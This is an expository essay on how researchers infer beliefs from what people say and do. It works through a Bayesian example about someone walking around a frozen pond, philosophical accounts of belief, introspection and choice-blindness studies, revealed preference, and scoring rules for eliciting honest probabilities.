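# Inferring beliefs from what agents say and from what they do

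## Beliefs as hidden states and the evidence for them

A belief is the state a person is in when they take something to be true. Psychologists, economists and philosophers all use beliefs to explain behaviour. For example, someone walks to the fridge because they want a beer and believe there is one inside. Nobody can see a belief, so researchers infer beliefs from what people say and do. Psychologists interview people or give them questionnaires, economists study what people buy and bet on, and researchers who work with infants record where the infants look.

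Inferring what someone believes is easy enough when their words and actions agree. But suppose Ann and a friend are standing beside a frozen pond, and the friend asks what she thinks of the ice. Ann says, "It will hold," and then walks around the pond. Does she believe the ice will hold?

### Constructs and measures

Philosophers use the word "belief" more broadly than most people do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), it covers roughly any case of taking something to be so, even that there is a coffee mug on the desk, and it doesn't imply doubt or long reflection. A belief also doesn't have to be in mind at the time. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, call a belief "occurrent" while it is at the front of a person's mind and "standing" when it is not, so Ann can still have a belief about the ice when she is halfway round the pond and thinking about lunch.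 On the usual view they describe, beliefs are unified by their role in action. Believing a claim typically disposes a person to act as if it were true, which is why Ann's detour is puzzling.

Measurement specialists distinguish constructs from measures. A construct is the hidden property that a researcher wants to know about, here Ann's belief. A measure is the recorded score that the researcher takes as evidence of it. *On the Nature and Direction of Relationships Between Constructs and Measures* (Edwards and Bagozzi, 2000) limits the term "measure" to the score itself, excluding the instrument and the act of collecting data. The measures here are therefore the "yes" and the "went round" that an observer would write down, not the friend's question or Ann's walk.

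Distinguishing an attribute from its measure allows for the possibility that the measure is wrong. Edwards and Bagozzi point out, for example, that being absent from work is different from a score on a question about days missed. Some psychologists once defined intelligence as whatever the Stanford-Binet test measures, and under that definition the test cannot be wrong.

Ann has supplied material for two sorts of measure. A verbal report is anything an agent says or writes about its own states, from an interview answer to a rating on a questionnaire. A behavioural measure is a score that comes from what the agent does, such as a choice, a gaze or a reaction time, and not from its self-description. (Ann's sentence mentions only the ice, but her friend asked what she thought, and hears the sentence as an answer to that.)

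### Two directions

Most researchers think that beliefs cause the measures used to infer them. Functionalists define a mental state by its typical causes and effects, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes assertion and intention among the typical effects of belief. Believing something typically leads a person to assert it, in conditions that favour sincere expression. Believing that an action would bring about some result typically leads a person to intend the action, if they desire that result and have no stronger desire against it.

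An agent states a belief or acts on it only under certain conditions, and acting on it also requires a desire. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason not to say so. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry and think that umbrellas work. Similarly, Ann, believing the ice will hold, crosses the pond only if she wants to reach the other side and has no better reason to take the path.

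Beliefs are taken to cause reports and actions, but a researcher reasons in the opposite direction, from the recorded report or action to the belief, much as a doctor infers measles from the rash it causes. This causal assumption can be disputed, since asking someone a question can prompt them to form a belief on the spot. Even if we assume it holds, inferring the belief requires information beyond how beliefs cause reports and actions.

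Some invented numbers show what is missing. Suppose Ann would say "it will hold" with probability 0.9 if she believed it. Suppose she would also say it with probability 0.3 if she did not, perhaps to sound bold or to close the subject. Before she speaks, her friend thinks it equally likely that she has the belief and that she lacks it, so the prior probability is 0.5. Write B for "Ann believes the ice will hold" and S for "Ann says so". Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the belief in the light of the remark:

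P(B | S) = P(S | B) × P(B) / [P(S | B) × P(B) + P(S | not B) × P(not B)]

= 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

If 100 of 200 people in Ann's position believe that the ice will hold, and 90 of those believers and 30 of the others say that it will, then 90 of the 120 people who say it believe it. The probability the friend wants, that of the belief given the remark, is therefore 0.75. It is easy to confuse with 0.9, the probability of the remark given the belief.

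The remark affects the friend's estimate only through the ratio of 0.9 to 0.3, which is 3. This likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the agent has the belief than if it does not. The rule is simpler in terms of odds, because the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Even odds become 3 to 1. A friend who knew Ann to be timid, and started at 0.1, would go from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 3 to 9, which is a probability of 0.25. A friend who started at 0.9 would end at about 0.96. If Ann said "it will hold" nine times in ten whatever she believed, the ratio would be 1 and her friend would learn nothing from the remark, even though its probability given the belief would still be 0.9.

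The same calculation applies to the walk. Suppose Ann would go round with probability 0.4 if she believed the ice would hold (because the path is pleasant) and 0.8 if she did not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, and the walk alone lowers the probability that she believes it from 0.5 to about 0.33. The friend can multiply the two ratios only if the remark and the walk are separate pieces of evidence.

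The figure of 0.3 is probably the hardest of these to estimate in real research. A researcher would have to find people who lack the belief and count how many of them profess it. But the researcher can identify such people only from their other reports and actions, which raise the same problem.

Ann's remark and her walk may both fit a single state of mind, and this possibility should be ruled out before calling her behaviour a mismatch. The 0.75 above is her friend's confidence about Ann, but Ann has her own confidence about the ice. Many formal models, as Mandelbaum and Ballarini note, treat belief as a matter of degree, on a scale from 0 to 1. If Ann is 0.95 sure that the ice will hold, she is confident enough to say "it will hold" in conversation. But she also sees a one-in-twenty chance of a soaking or worse, which is too great a risk to take to save three minutes.

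### What Ann believes if she is not hedging

The case is harder if Ann is sincere and quite sure that the ice will hold. She would bet a lot on it, she is in a hurry, and she doesn't particularly like the path, yet she turns aside whenever she reaches the edge. Philosophers disagree about what such a person believes. The answer matters for measuring belief because it determines whether one of Ann's two measures is wrong or the mismatch between them is a fact about her belief.

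One answer is that the walk measures something other than belief. Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, uses the example of the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet out from the canyon's rim. Visitors who step onto it surely believe that it will hold, yet some of them cling to the side. Gendler calls their state "alief", a linked cluster of a representation, a feeling and a readied movement. Features of the surroundings, or the person's own thoughts, set it off automatically. Its content here is roughly "really high up, not safe, get off". On this view, the visitor's belief is what they endorse when asked, bet money on and reason from.

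Gendler distinguishes this from more familiar conditions. The visitors are not deceiving themselves or anyone else, and they are not discounting a small risk and hoping for the best, as the 0.95 version of Ann would be if she crossed. Forgetting doesn't explain such behavior either. Gendler once borrowed cash because she had left her wallet at home, and she searched her bag for the wallet to put the cash in while explaining that she didn't have it. On this view, Ann believes that the ice will hold and alieves that it is thin, so an observer who counts "went round" as evidence against her belief is mistaken, and her verbal report is the measure to trust.

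Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, replies that this draws too sharp a line between reasoned belief and automatic response. Avowals often don't respond to evidence, particularly on matters close to a person's politics or self-image, while habits can. When he starts parking in a new lot, he also changes the direction he walks after work, sometimes immediately. Gendler's account is also harder to apply to Ann. In Gendler's examples, the subject's overall behaviour still fits the belief, and only a flinch or a fumble conflicts with it. Ann's detour is more sustained than a flinch, and if she takes it every time, her settled conduct on the ice conflicts with what she says and bets. It is then less obvious that we should go by her words in deciding what she believes.

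Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have a representation with that content stored in the mind and available for use in reasoning. Schwitzgebel (2022) describes this view, which he rejects, in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*. It makes belief a yes-or-no matter, since it is hard to see how a representation could be half-stored. It also allows for contradictory beliefs, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, hold that people keep their beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict each other without the person noticing. Their main case is someone who professes racial equality but crosses the street to avoid people of another race. They argue that this person has both an egalitarian belief, which guides speech and conscious planning, and a racist one, which guides low-level behaviour.

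If Ann is like that, both measures of her beliefs are accurate, but they pick up different beliefs, and it would be a mistake to assume that there was only one to find. Storing a belief also differs from accessing it. A man who reads that a bridge is closed, but drives towards it out of habit the next morning, may have stored the right belief and failed to retrieve it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that such questions have empirical answers. For example, someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets, but has never considered whether there are fewer than 127, should take longer to agree to the second claim than to the first, because they have to infer it.

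The main rival to this picture is dispositionalism, which holds that believing something is being prone to act, and on most recent versions also to think and feel, in the ways typical of people who believe it. Its best-known source is Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In a passage Schwitzgebel quotes, Ryle says that believing the ice is dangerously thin is partly to say so readily and to object when others deny it, but also "to skate warily, to shudder, to dwell in imagination on possible disasters". Ann moves like someone who believes the ice is thin, though she talks as if it were sound.

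Ryle would also object to the phrase "hidden state". He argued against what he called the official doctrine, on which each mind is private and other people can only make shaky inferences about it from the movements of a body. He compares its adherents to a foreigner at a cricket match who has seen the bowling, the batting and the wicket-keeping, and asks which player supplies the team spirit. Team spirit is the keenness with which the players do those things, not something separate behind them. Likewise, on a Rylean view, Ann's walk is part of what her believing consists in, and no separate item inside her has to cause it. The arithmetic of the previous section still applies, but Ann's friend is now using one remark and one walk to estimate the rest of the pattern, such as whether Ann would let a child skate or whether she would run out after a dog.

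If the pattern is mixed throughout, Schwitzgebel says that Ann is in between believing and not believing, and that a careful observer should refuse to answer yes or no. He compares this to a computer that runs well except after a print job. Whether it counts as stable depends on whether the person asking wants to play games on it or print a dissertation. Similarly, "Ann believes the ice will hold" is a fair description if the skating club is about to debate opening the pond, but it would mislead someone on the far bank who is waiting for her to come across. On this account neither measure is in error, and a researcher who averaged them or threw one out would discard the finding that they differ.

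Not every lapse makes a belief an in-between case. If Ann took the detour to look at the ducks, it doesn't count against her belief. But such excuses must have limits, or no conduct would ever count against a belief. Schwitzgebel admits that he has no exact rule for where those limits fall.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, reaches a similar view by starting from prediction. To predict what a person will do, we treat them as rational, work out which beliefs and desires they ought to have given their situation, and expect them to act accordingly. For Dennett, really believing something is just being a system for which that belief appears in the most predictive interpretation. He contrasts this with a stronger realism that likens having a belief to having a virus, which a person either has or doesn't have, whatever observers think. Suppose one reading of Ann is that she trusts the ice and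 has an odd attachment to paths, and another is that she distrusts it and likes to sound brave. If both predict the rest of her behaviour equally well, and no third reading does better, Dennett would say that there is no further fact about which is right. Neither measure could then be wrong about her belief, because she would have no definite belief about the ice.

He also warns that language often forces people to be more exact than their thoughts were, as when a customer asks for some baked beans and the waiter says, "How many?" Ann may have had no opinion as definite as "it will hold" until her friend asked.

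An experiment could probably settle only part of the dispute between these accounts. Reaction times might show that a representation was stored in memory, ready for use, but a dispositionalist could accept the result and still deny that the representation is the belief. Schwitzgebel anticipates this kind of result with an analogy to extraversion. Even if extraversion turned out to depend on some internal switch, he says, nobody should define it as having the switch on. The representationalists' best reply is that a list of dispositions only redescribes Ann's behaviour, whereas two stored beliefs, if she has them, would explain it. That seems right, though the explanation is only as good as the independent evidence for the two stores. Part of the dispute is over which use of the word "belief" is most helpful, and Schwitzgebel says that part of his own case is pragmatic.

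The choice still has practical consequences. One widely used values questionnaire asks people how important power (social power, authority and wealth) is to them. If sincere assent is enough for holding a value, this is an excellent method. If holding a value also means living by it, Schwitzgebel argues, people may not know the answer, and the questionnaire records what they say about themselves. He draws a similar lesson for studies of children: if they come to know something gradually, equally good methods should give different ages for when they know it, and the disagreement doesn't mean that one of the methods is flawed.

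Bayes' rule gave a probability of 0.75 to the statement that Ann believes the ice will hold, which makes sense only if the statement is definitely true or false. If Ann is in between, her friend would do better to ask narrower questions that do have answers, such as whether she would say the same thing tomorrow, or whether she would cross if someone on the far side called for help. The remark and the walk are evidence about each of these questions, though the two are seldom equally strong.

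## From a report back to a belief

The probabilities that Ann's friend used to interpret her remark were invented. To replace them with real estimates, a researcher needs an account of the response process, the steps by which a hidden state and a question together produce an answer.

### How a question becomes an answer

Survey researchers usually describe answering a question in five steps. A respondent understands the question, retrieves relevant information, forms a judgement, fits it to the answers on offer, and edits the result for whoever is listening. When her friend asks what she thinks of the ice, Ann has to work out that the question is about its strength, not its colour. She might then remember a week of hard frost and judge that the ice is sound. If her friend wants a yes or a no, she has to turn "95 per cent sure" into one of the two. She may also keep any small doubt to herself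 so as not to seem timid.

An error at any step can make the answer differ from the belief, and the remedy depends on the step. An anonymous questionnaire gives Ann less reason to sound brave, but it won't help if she has misread the question.

Schwarz (2003) notes that psychologists and survey methodologists have identified many of these processes. One way to find them is to vary a single detail of a question and see how the answers change. For example, when researchers asked people how successful they had been in life, 34% of a representative sample reported high success on a scale from −5 to 5, but only 13% did on a scale from 0 to 10. Both scales have eleven points, and there is no reason to think that one group had been more successful than the other.

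The usual explanation is that the numbers change how people understand the question. People take a 0 at the bottom of the scale to mean an absence of success, and a −5 to mean outright failure. Someone with a middling career is further from failure than from an absence of success, so they rate themselves higher on the scale with negative numbers, even though their opinion of their career may be the same. A researcher who gave one scale to pensioners and the other to students would find a gap in satisfaction caused by the questionnaire.

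Offering a list of possible answers also affects what people report. Asked for the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life, 61.5% of a sample chose "to think for themselves" from a list, but only 4.6% gave that sort of answer without one. It isn't obvious which figure is nearer the truth. An open question misses people who hold the belief but don't think to mention it, and a list picks up people who tick whatever sounds good. In terms of Bayes' rule, the list probably makes the answer more likely both from people who hold the belief and from people who don't, and the two percentages don't show how much of the rise comes from each group.

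### Asking people why

These examples assume the respondent has something relevant to retrieve. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often have nothing relevant to retrieve when they explain their own choices.

Their best-known evidence comes from a study that they ran as a consumer survey. 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality, and explained why. The four pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had any effect, "usually with a worried glance at the interviewer". A similar survey of 378 people, using four different nightgowns, also produced a preference for garments on the right. (Nisbett and Wilson found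 this by accident. They had been trying to influence people with the smell of the clothes, which didn't work.)

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to prompt a particular answer later. For instance, students who had learned "ocean-moon" were expected to say "Tide" more often when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the target words, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all of the pairs, but they hardly ever gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

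The studies show that a group's explanations left out a real cause, but not which people's explanations were wrong. If 10% of the students would have said the target word without the prompt, then about half of the prompted students who said it would have done so anyway, and "my mother uses it" could fully explain their answer. Similarly, about a quarter of the shoppers would have picked the right-hand stockings if position had made no difference.

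People also credit causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Cutting the description made no detectable difference to the reported emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who read the shorter version were shown the description afterwards, and predicted that it would have increased the impact for them too.

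So the students who had read the description knew no more about its effect than the students who hadn't. To explain this, Nisbett and Wilson propose that people apply a general theory of what causes what, instead of recalling what moved them, and that an observer can apply the same theory. A man who is asked why he enjoyed a party may reason that people enjoy parties when they like the guests, check quickly that his worst enemies weren't there, and say that he liked the people.

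This account predicts that self-explanations will be accurate when the common theory is right, and that observers will do equally well. Nisbett tested both predictions with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied whether the file described her as attractive, gave her superb academic credentials, mentioned a serious car accident, or said she spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each of these five factors had influenced each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw a file, were told about the factors in a sentence or so and guessed how each would affect them.

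| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers knew what had affected their view of the applicant's intelligence, probably because everyone knows that academic credentials are supposed to count. But the observers knew it too, with a correlation of 0.98. The readers had almost no idea what had affected their other three ratings, and the observers made much the same mistakes.

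Each of these correlations rests on only five factors, so the exact values aren't very reliable. Critics who reanalysed the data also objected to the statistical tests, and concluded that the readers did have some access to their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson concede that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were bad at predicting which factors would matter. They also concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly, and that the factor under study may have mattered less than another that people reported correctly.

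The study's most useful legacy may be its standard of proof. Nisbett and Wilson say that a person's report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the report of an observer who has a general description of the situation. A correct report alone doesn't show that the person has looked into their own mind, since an outsider might have guessed the same thing. The standard tests for privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks.

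### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, reply that most of these studies asked people the wrong question, and asked it too late. In their model, people can report what they are attending to, which they hold in a short-term memory with room for perhaps four items. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head will at some point be holding 315 (seven 45s) and later 765, and can say so. But nobody can describe how they know that 3 plus 4 is 7, because the answer comes from long-term memory without any intermediate steps. As a skill becomes automatic with practice, its intermediate steps stop passing through short-term memory, so an expert may be able to report less than a beginner.

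The best time to ask is therefore during the task. Ericsson and Simon recommend having people think aloud, saying whatever is in their minds without trying to explain it. Asking people immediately after the task to report everything they remember can also work well. After a longer delay, they have to search long-term memory and may fill gaps by inference. Even during the task, asking for reasons can change how people do it, because they may have to work out something they wouldn't otherwise have thought about.

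They cite a card-sorting experiment in which people stated the rule they were following as they sorted. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, people put the card where they had said they would. But someone who has just said where a card will go has an obvious reason to put it there. An experiment on learning to tell stimuli apart provides stronger support, because people described the basis of their responses only afterwards. Their descriptions accounted for more than 90% of what they had done.

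Both papers discuss a puzzle that Norman Maier set in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and the task was to tie them together. When people got stuck, Maier wandered past and casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Yet fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Nisbett and Wilson add that some people first saw Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which didn't help anyone solve the puzzle. All of them said the twirling had helped and denied that the swinging cord had played a part.

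Ericsson and Simon note that the people who didn't report the hint described the solution as arriving in a single step, while everyone who described more than one step did report it. They suggest that the hint sometimes led straight to the solution and passed through short-term memory too briefly to be reported. On their model, people who credited the twirled weight would have been filling that gap by inference. This seems plausible, but it doesn't help a researcher who has only the explanation and can't tell whether it came from memory or inference.

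The question itself can make people more likely to infer their answer than to remember it. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which people took a fake pill before a series of electric shocks. The experimenter told them that the pill would cause palpitations and trembling, which the shocks themselves produce. They tolerated four times as much current as people who had no pill to blame for their symptoms. When the experimenter told them that they had taken more shock than average and asked why, a typical answer was that the person had built radios as a teenager and had perhaps got used to shocks. Only 3 of 12 said that they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. But as Ericsson and Simon observe, people can't remember why they differed from another group, because they never made the comparison.

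The same is true of the stockings. No shopper could have noticed the preference for the right-hand pair, because it appears only when someone counts many shoppers' choices. The shoppers who said that position hadn't affected them, when it had, were still mistaken, though this makes their mistake more forgivable.

It is less clear what they were mistaken about. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking study, objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself. Nisbett and Wilson admit that the reason for the position effect "is not obvious", and suggest that shoppers may have had a habit of looking around before settling on something. Suppose this is right, and a shopper handles all four pairs and finds that the last one feels softest. If she says, "I chose it because it felt softest," she has described her decision correctly,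 even though position helped to cause the feeling. Another shopper might have had no such impression and made it up when the interviewer asked. The study can't distinguish these two cases, because nobody found out what the shoppers were thinking as they chose.

The objection seems right about what the study fails to show. But an interviewer who asked the shoppers what influenced them would still have gotten the wrong answer.

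### Choice blindness

One way around this problem is to ask people to explain a choice they didn't make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) did this with photographs of faces in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* describes the set-up. A researcher showed each participant photographs of two young women, whom an independent group had judged equally attractive, and the participant chose the one they found more attractive. On some trials, the researcher then covertly swapped the photographs, so that the participant received the one they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice.

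Participants often failed to notice and gave reasons for preferring the face they had turned down. If a man says he chose a woman for her smile, but the woman he chose wasn't smiling, the smile can't have been his reason. If he is sincere, this is confabulation, a sincere but false account of one's own states or reasons.

The same group later repeated the trick with jam and tea, secretly switching the contents of the sample containers after people had chosen. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. These results are evidence against the idea that people missed the swapped faces only because they found the two women equally attractive.

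Johansson told BPS Research Digest that interviews after the face experiment had confirmed that the effect was real, and that people were not just afraid to say that something odd was going on. The researchers also compared the reasons people gave for their real choices with those they gave for the swapped ones, and found no difference in emotional engagement, detail or confidence.

*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a way of continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, which had been cited constantly but had not led to a research programme. The finding means that fluency is poor evidence that a stated reason is true, because someone who remembers why they chose a face and someone who is improvising could give equally fluent answers. If people are as confident and detailed about invented reasons as about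 real ones, the likelihood ratio for confidence and detail is close to 1, and a listener learns almost nothing from them about whether the reason is true. Equal fluency also means that the finding doesn't show that people make up the reasons for their ordinary choices.

### Reporting the weights in a choice

Real choices often involve visible features, like the price of a flat or the size of its kitchen. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people know how much such features matter to them. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, each described in a table of nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a second version, participants chose between real films and had to watch the trailer for one they picked.

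The researchers then worked out from each person's choices how much weight they had given to each attribute. In the textbook model of such choices, a person scores each option by multiplying every attribute by its weight and adding up the results:

V(A) = w₁x₁(A) + w₂x₂(A) + … + w₉x₉(A)

Here V(A) is the value of home A, x₁(A) is its score on the first attribute, and w₁ is how much the person cares about that attribute. The person chooses the home with the higher total. But people often take short cuts. They may choose on a single attribute, weight all the attributes they care about equally, or note only which home is better on each attribute and not by how much. Morris and colleagues therefore fitted models with and without these short cuts, and compared the results with what participants said about their weights and method. Only about 40% of participants fitted the textbook model, although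 earlier studies of self-knowledge had assumed that everyone did.

The reports were good. The correlation between each participant's reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Around half of the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, so they needed only to name it to get a correlation of 1. Without the participants who used only one attribute, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

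The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes. Their mean guess was 0.44, which was too low, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. Senior faculty were furthest off, at 0.32. The experts were much better at predicting how many participants would get the method right, which they put at 36%.

Accurate reports wouldn't have impressed Nisbett and Wilson unless they were more accurate than an observer's. So Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to another person, who estimated the weights and was paid more for closer estimates. These observers had far more information than the ones in Nisbett's job-applicant study, who had only a summary of the factors. Morris's observers averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, while the participants averaged 0.80 and 0.57. The participants therefore knew something about their own choices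 that they couldn't have learned just from watching themselves choose or from common theories about what matters in a home.

They may still not have got it by looking inward. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people sometimes know their own quirks, and a participant who has always hated small flats could report a high weight on size without any insight into the last hundred choices. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they were judging. Both results count against the idea, though a quirk needn't depend on either experience or demographics. A better test, which the researchers propose, would be to alter someone's weights in a way that they couldn't predict, perhaps with a subtle visual cue, and see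 whether their report changes to match. (Researchers have since run a parallel study of choice weights in language models.)

The results conflict with the older studies less than they first appear to. The nine attributes were labelled in a table, and participants were told at the start to pay attention to how they chose, though not that they would have to report on it. Nobody asked them whether they favoured the home on the right. Ericsson and Simon's model predicts that people can report what they attended to in these conditions. Nisbett and Wilson would also have expected accurate reports, since the attributes were obvious and plausible influences, but they would have expected observers to do just as well.

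One recent result points in the other direction. In a student thesis, Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that differed on nine attributes, and then rank the attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that had mattered most in their choices, close to the 11% expected from blind guessing. However, Morris and colleagues used 100 choices because their simulations showed that measuring a person's weights required a large number. With 27 choices, some of the mismatch may come from errors in the fitted weights rather than in what people said.

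### Believing something and knowing why one acted

Nearly all of these experiments asked people why they did something or what influenced them. Ann's "it will hold" doesn't answer that sort of question. She would be answering one if her friend asked why she went round the pond and she said that she liked the path.

Haeffel and Howard (2010), in *Self-Report*, complain that psychologists cite Nisbett and Wilson's paper against all self-reports, though it was never a general condemnation. Nisbett and Wilson say that people know what they are attending to and currently sensing, and know more than an observer does about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. Haeffel and Howard add that people can validly report their beliefs and attitudes. Even Baumeister, Vohs and Funder, in *Psychology as the Science of Self-Reports and Finger Movements*, who want psychologists to spend much more time observing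 behaviour, accept that there is little alternative to asking people what they think or feel.

The two kinds of report aren't perfectly distinct. Ericsson and Simon object that Nisbett and Wilson never define the difference between the contents of the mind, which people supposedly know, and its processes, which they supposedly don't. The intermediate results of a calculation could be called either. Some of the evidence in Nisbett and Wilson's review also concerns states rather than reasons. In one experiment, people afraid of snakes heard what they thought was their own heartbeat, which sped up before electric shocks but stayed steady when they saw pictures of snakes. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds weren't their heartbeats. But the two groups gave similar answers when asked how frightened they were of snakes. Either the first group had become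 less afraid and didn't report it, or something else brought them closer to the snake.

An experiment on school students comes closest to showing a failure to report a belief. The researchers first used a questionnaire to record the students' opinions on busing children between schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, the students discussed busing in small groups with a well-prepared student who was secretly working for the researchers and argued against the rest. Afterward, most of those who had supported busing opposed it. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers against the questionnaire. On average, the former supporters remembered having been against busing all along.

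These students were badly wrong about what they had believed two weeks earlier, though they may have been right about what they believed at that moment. Researchers should therefore ask people what they believe at the time, and be more suspicious of their accounts of how they came to believe it. Likewise, Ann's friend could treat Ann's reason for going round the pond as a theory about her, and test it by seeing which way she goes when the path is flooded.

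## From an action back to a belief

When Ann walks round the pond, it is natural to conclude that she doubts the ice. But how much doubt it takes to send her round depends on what she stands to gain and lose. Suppose that crossing saves her three minutes if the ice holds and gives her a soaking if it breaks, and let p be her confidence that it will hold. If she weighs each outcome by its probability, she crosses only if

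p × gain > (1 − p) × loss

or, rearranged, only if p is greater than loss / (gain + loss).

If Ann values saving three minutes at 1 and a soaking at −99, she crosses the ice only when her probability p that it will hold is above 0.99. At 95% sure, she expects to gain 0.95 and lose 4.95, so she takes the path. If the pond is only ankle-deep and she values wet feet at −1, the threshold falls to 0.5. Ann would then cross, but someone who was 30% sure would still walk round. Two people who face different losses can therefore take the same detour, even though one is nearly certain that the ice will hold and the other expects it to break.

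Ann's friend would learn much more from a crossing than from a detour. On the deep pond, a crossing would show that Ann's confidence was above 0.99, while a detour shows only that it was below 0.99. But the friend can draw either conclusion only if she knows how much Ann minds a soaking. She could offer Ann more and more money to cross, but the amount at which Ann agrees wouldn't be enough to work out Ann's confidence. If Ann agrees when the total gain reaches 20, her confidence is about 0.83 if she minds a soaking as much as losing 99, but 0.95 if she minds it as much as losing 380.

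### Manski's case for asking

Economists have the same problem whenever people choose without knowing how things will turn out. They usually infer people's preferences from their choices, a method called revealed preference analysis. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, objects that many combinations of preferences and expectations can produce the same choices.

One of his examples is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of some money. If the responder accepts, they divide it as proposed, and if not, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have taken as evidence that people like fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer, who combine two sets of preferences with three sets of expectations. Selfish proposers want as much as possible for themselves, while fair-minded ones care equally about both players' payoffs. With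 $12 to divide, they would make these offers:

| Expected chance that the responder accepts | Selfish proposer | Fair-minded proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for half | $3 | $6 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for half | $6 | $6 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% only for the full $12 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six proposers offer an even split. The selfish proposer in the middle row, for instance, offers $6 because he thinks responders would always accept it but would accept $4 only half the time, which would leave him with $4 on average. An experimenter who sees him offer $6 can't tell whether he is fair or just afraid of a refusal.

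Economists have usually closed this gap by assuming that people's expectations are correct. Manski finds this implausible. To know how much their earnings would rise with more schooling, young people would have to solve a problem that labour economists still disagree about. A wrong assumption can also seriously mislead researchers. If young people ignore their own ability when they estimate the returns to schooling, but a researcher assumes they account for it, the researcher may conclude from their choices that they don't care about the returns at all.

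Manski's remedy is to ask people for their probabilities and combine the answers with data on their choices. Since the early 1990s, economists have increasingly asked survey respondents for the probability of events such as losing their jobs or becoming victims of crime. For people whose beliefs are too vague for a single number, Manski suggests asking for a range. A probability is more useful than a statement like "it will hold". If Ann says that she is 95% sure and then walks round, her friend can take the 95% as her belief and infer from the walk that she minds a soaking at least 19 times as much as she values the short cut. But this works only if 95% is Ann's real probability and she acts on it.

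### Paying for honest probabilities

Ann has little reason to work out an exact probability for a friend, and she may inflate it to sound bold. Experimenters try to solve both problems by paying for accuracy, but some ways of paying make matters worse. Suppose the friend plans to test the ice with a heavy sack. She asks Ann for the probability, q, that the ice will hold, and promises her q pounds if it holds and 1 − q pounds if it breaks. If Ann is 80% sure and says so, she can expect 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, or 68p. If she claims to be certain, she can expect 80p, so she earns more on average by exaggerating.

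A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which people expect to do best by stating their real probability. In the quadratic rule, the penalty grows with the square of the error. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, studied a version that pays in chances of winning $8. Someone who states a probability of q wins the prize with probability

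1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens, and

1 − q² if it doesn't.

If the person's real probability is p, their overall chance of winning is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The person controls only q, which appears only in the last term on the right. That term is a penalty for any gap between q and p, and is zero when they are equal. Someone who is 80% sure has an 84% chance of winning if they say 80%, 83% if they say 70%, and 80% if they say 60%.

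Earlier scoring rules paid more money for more accurate answers, which gave cautious people a reason to move their answers towards 50% to make their earnings more predictable. Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule* fixes the size of the prize, so answers affect only the chance of winning it. In theory, anyone who wants the best chance of winning should then tell the truth, whatever their attitude to risk.

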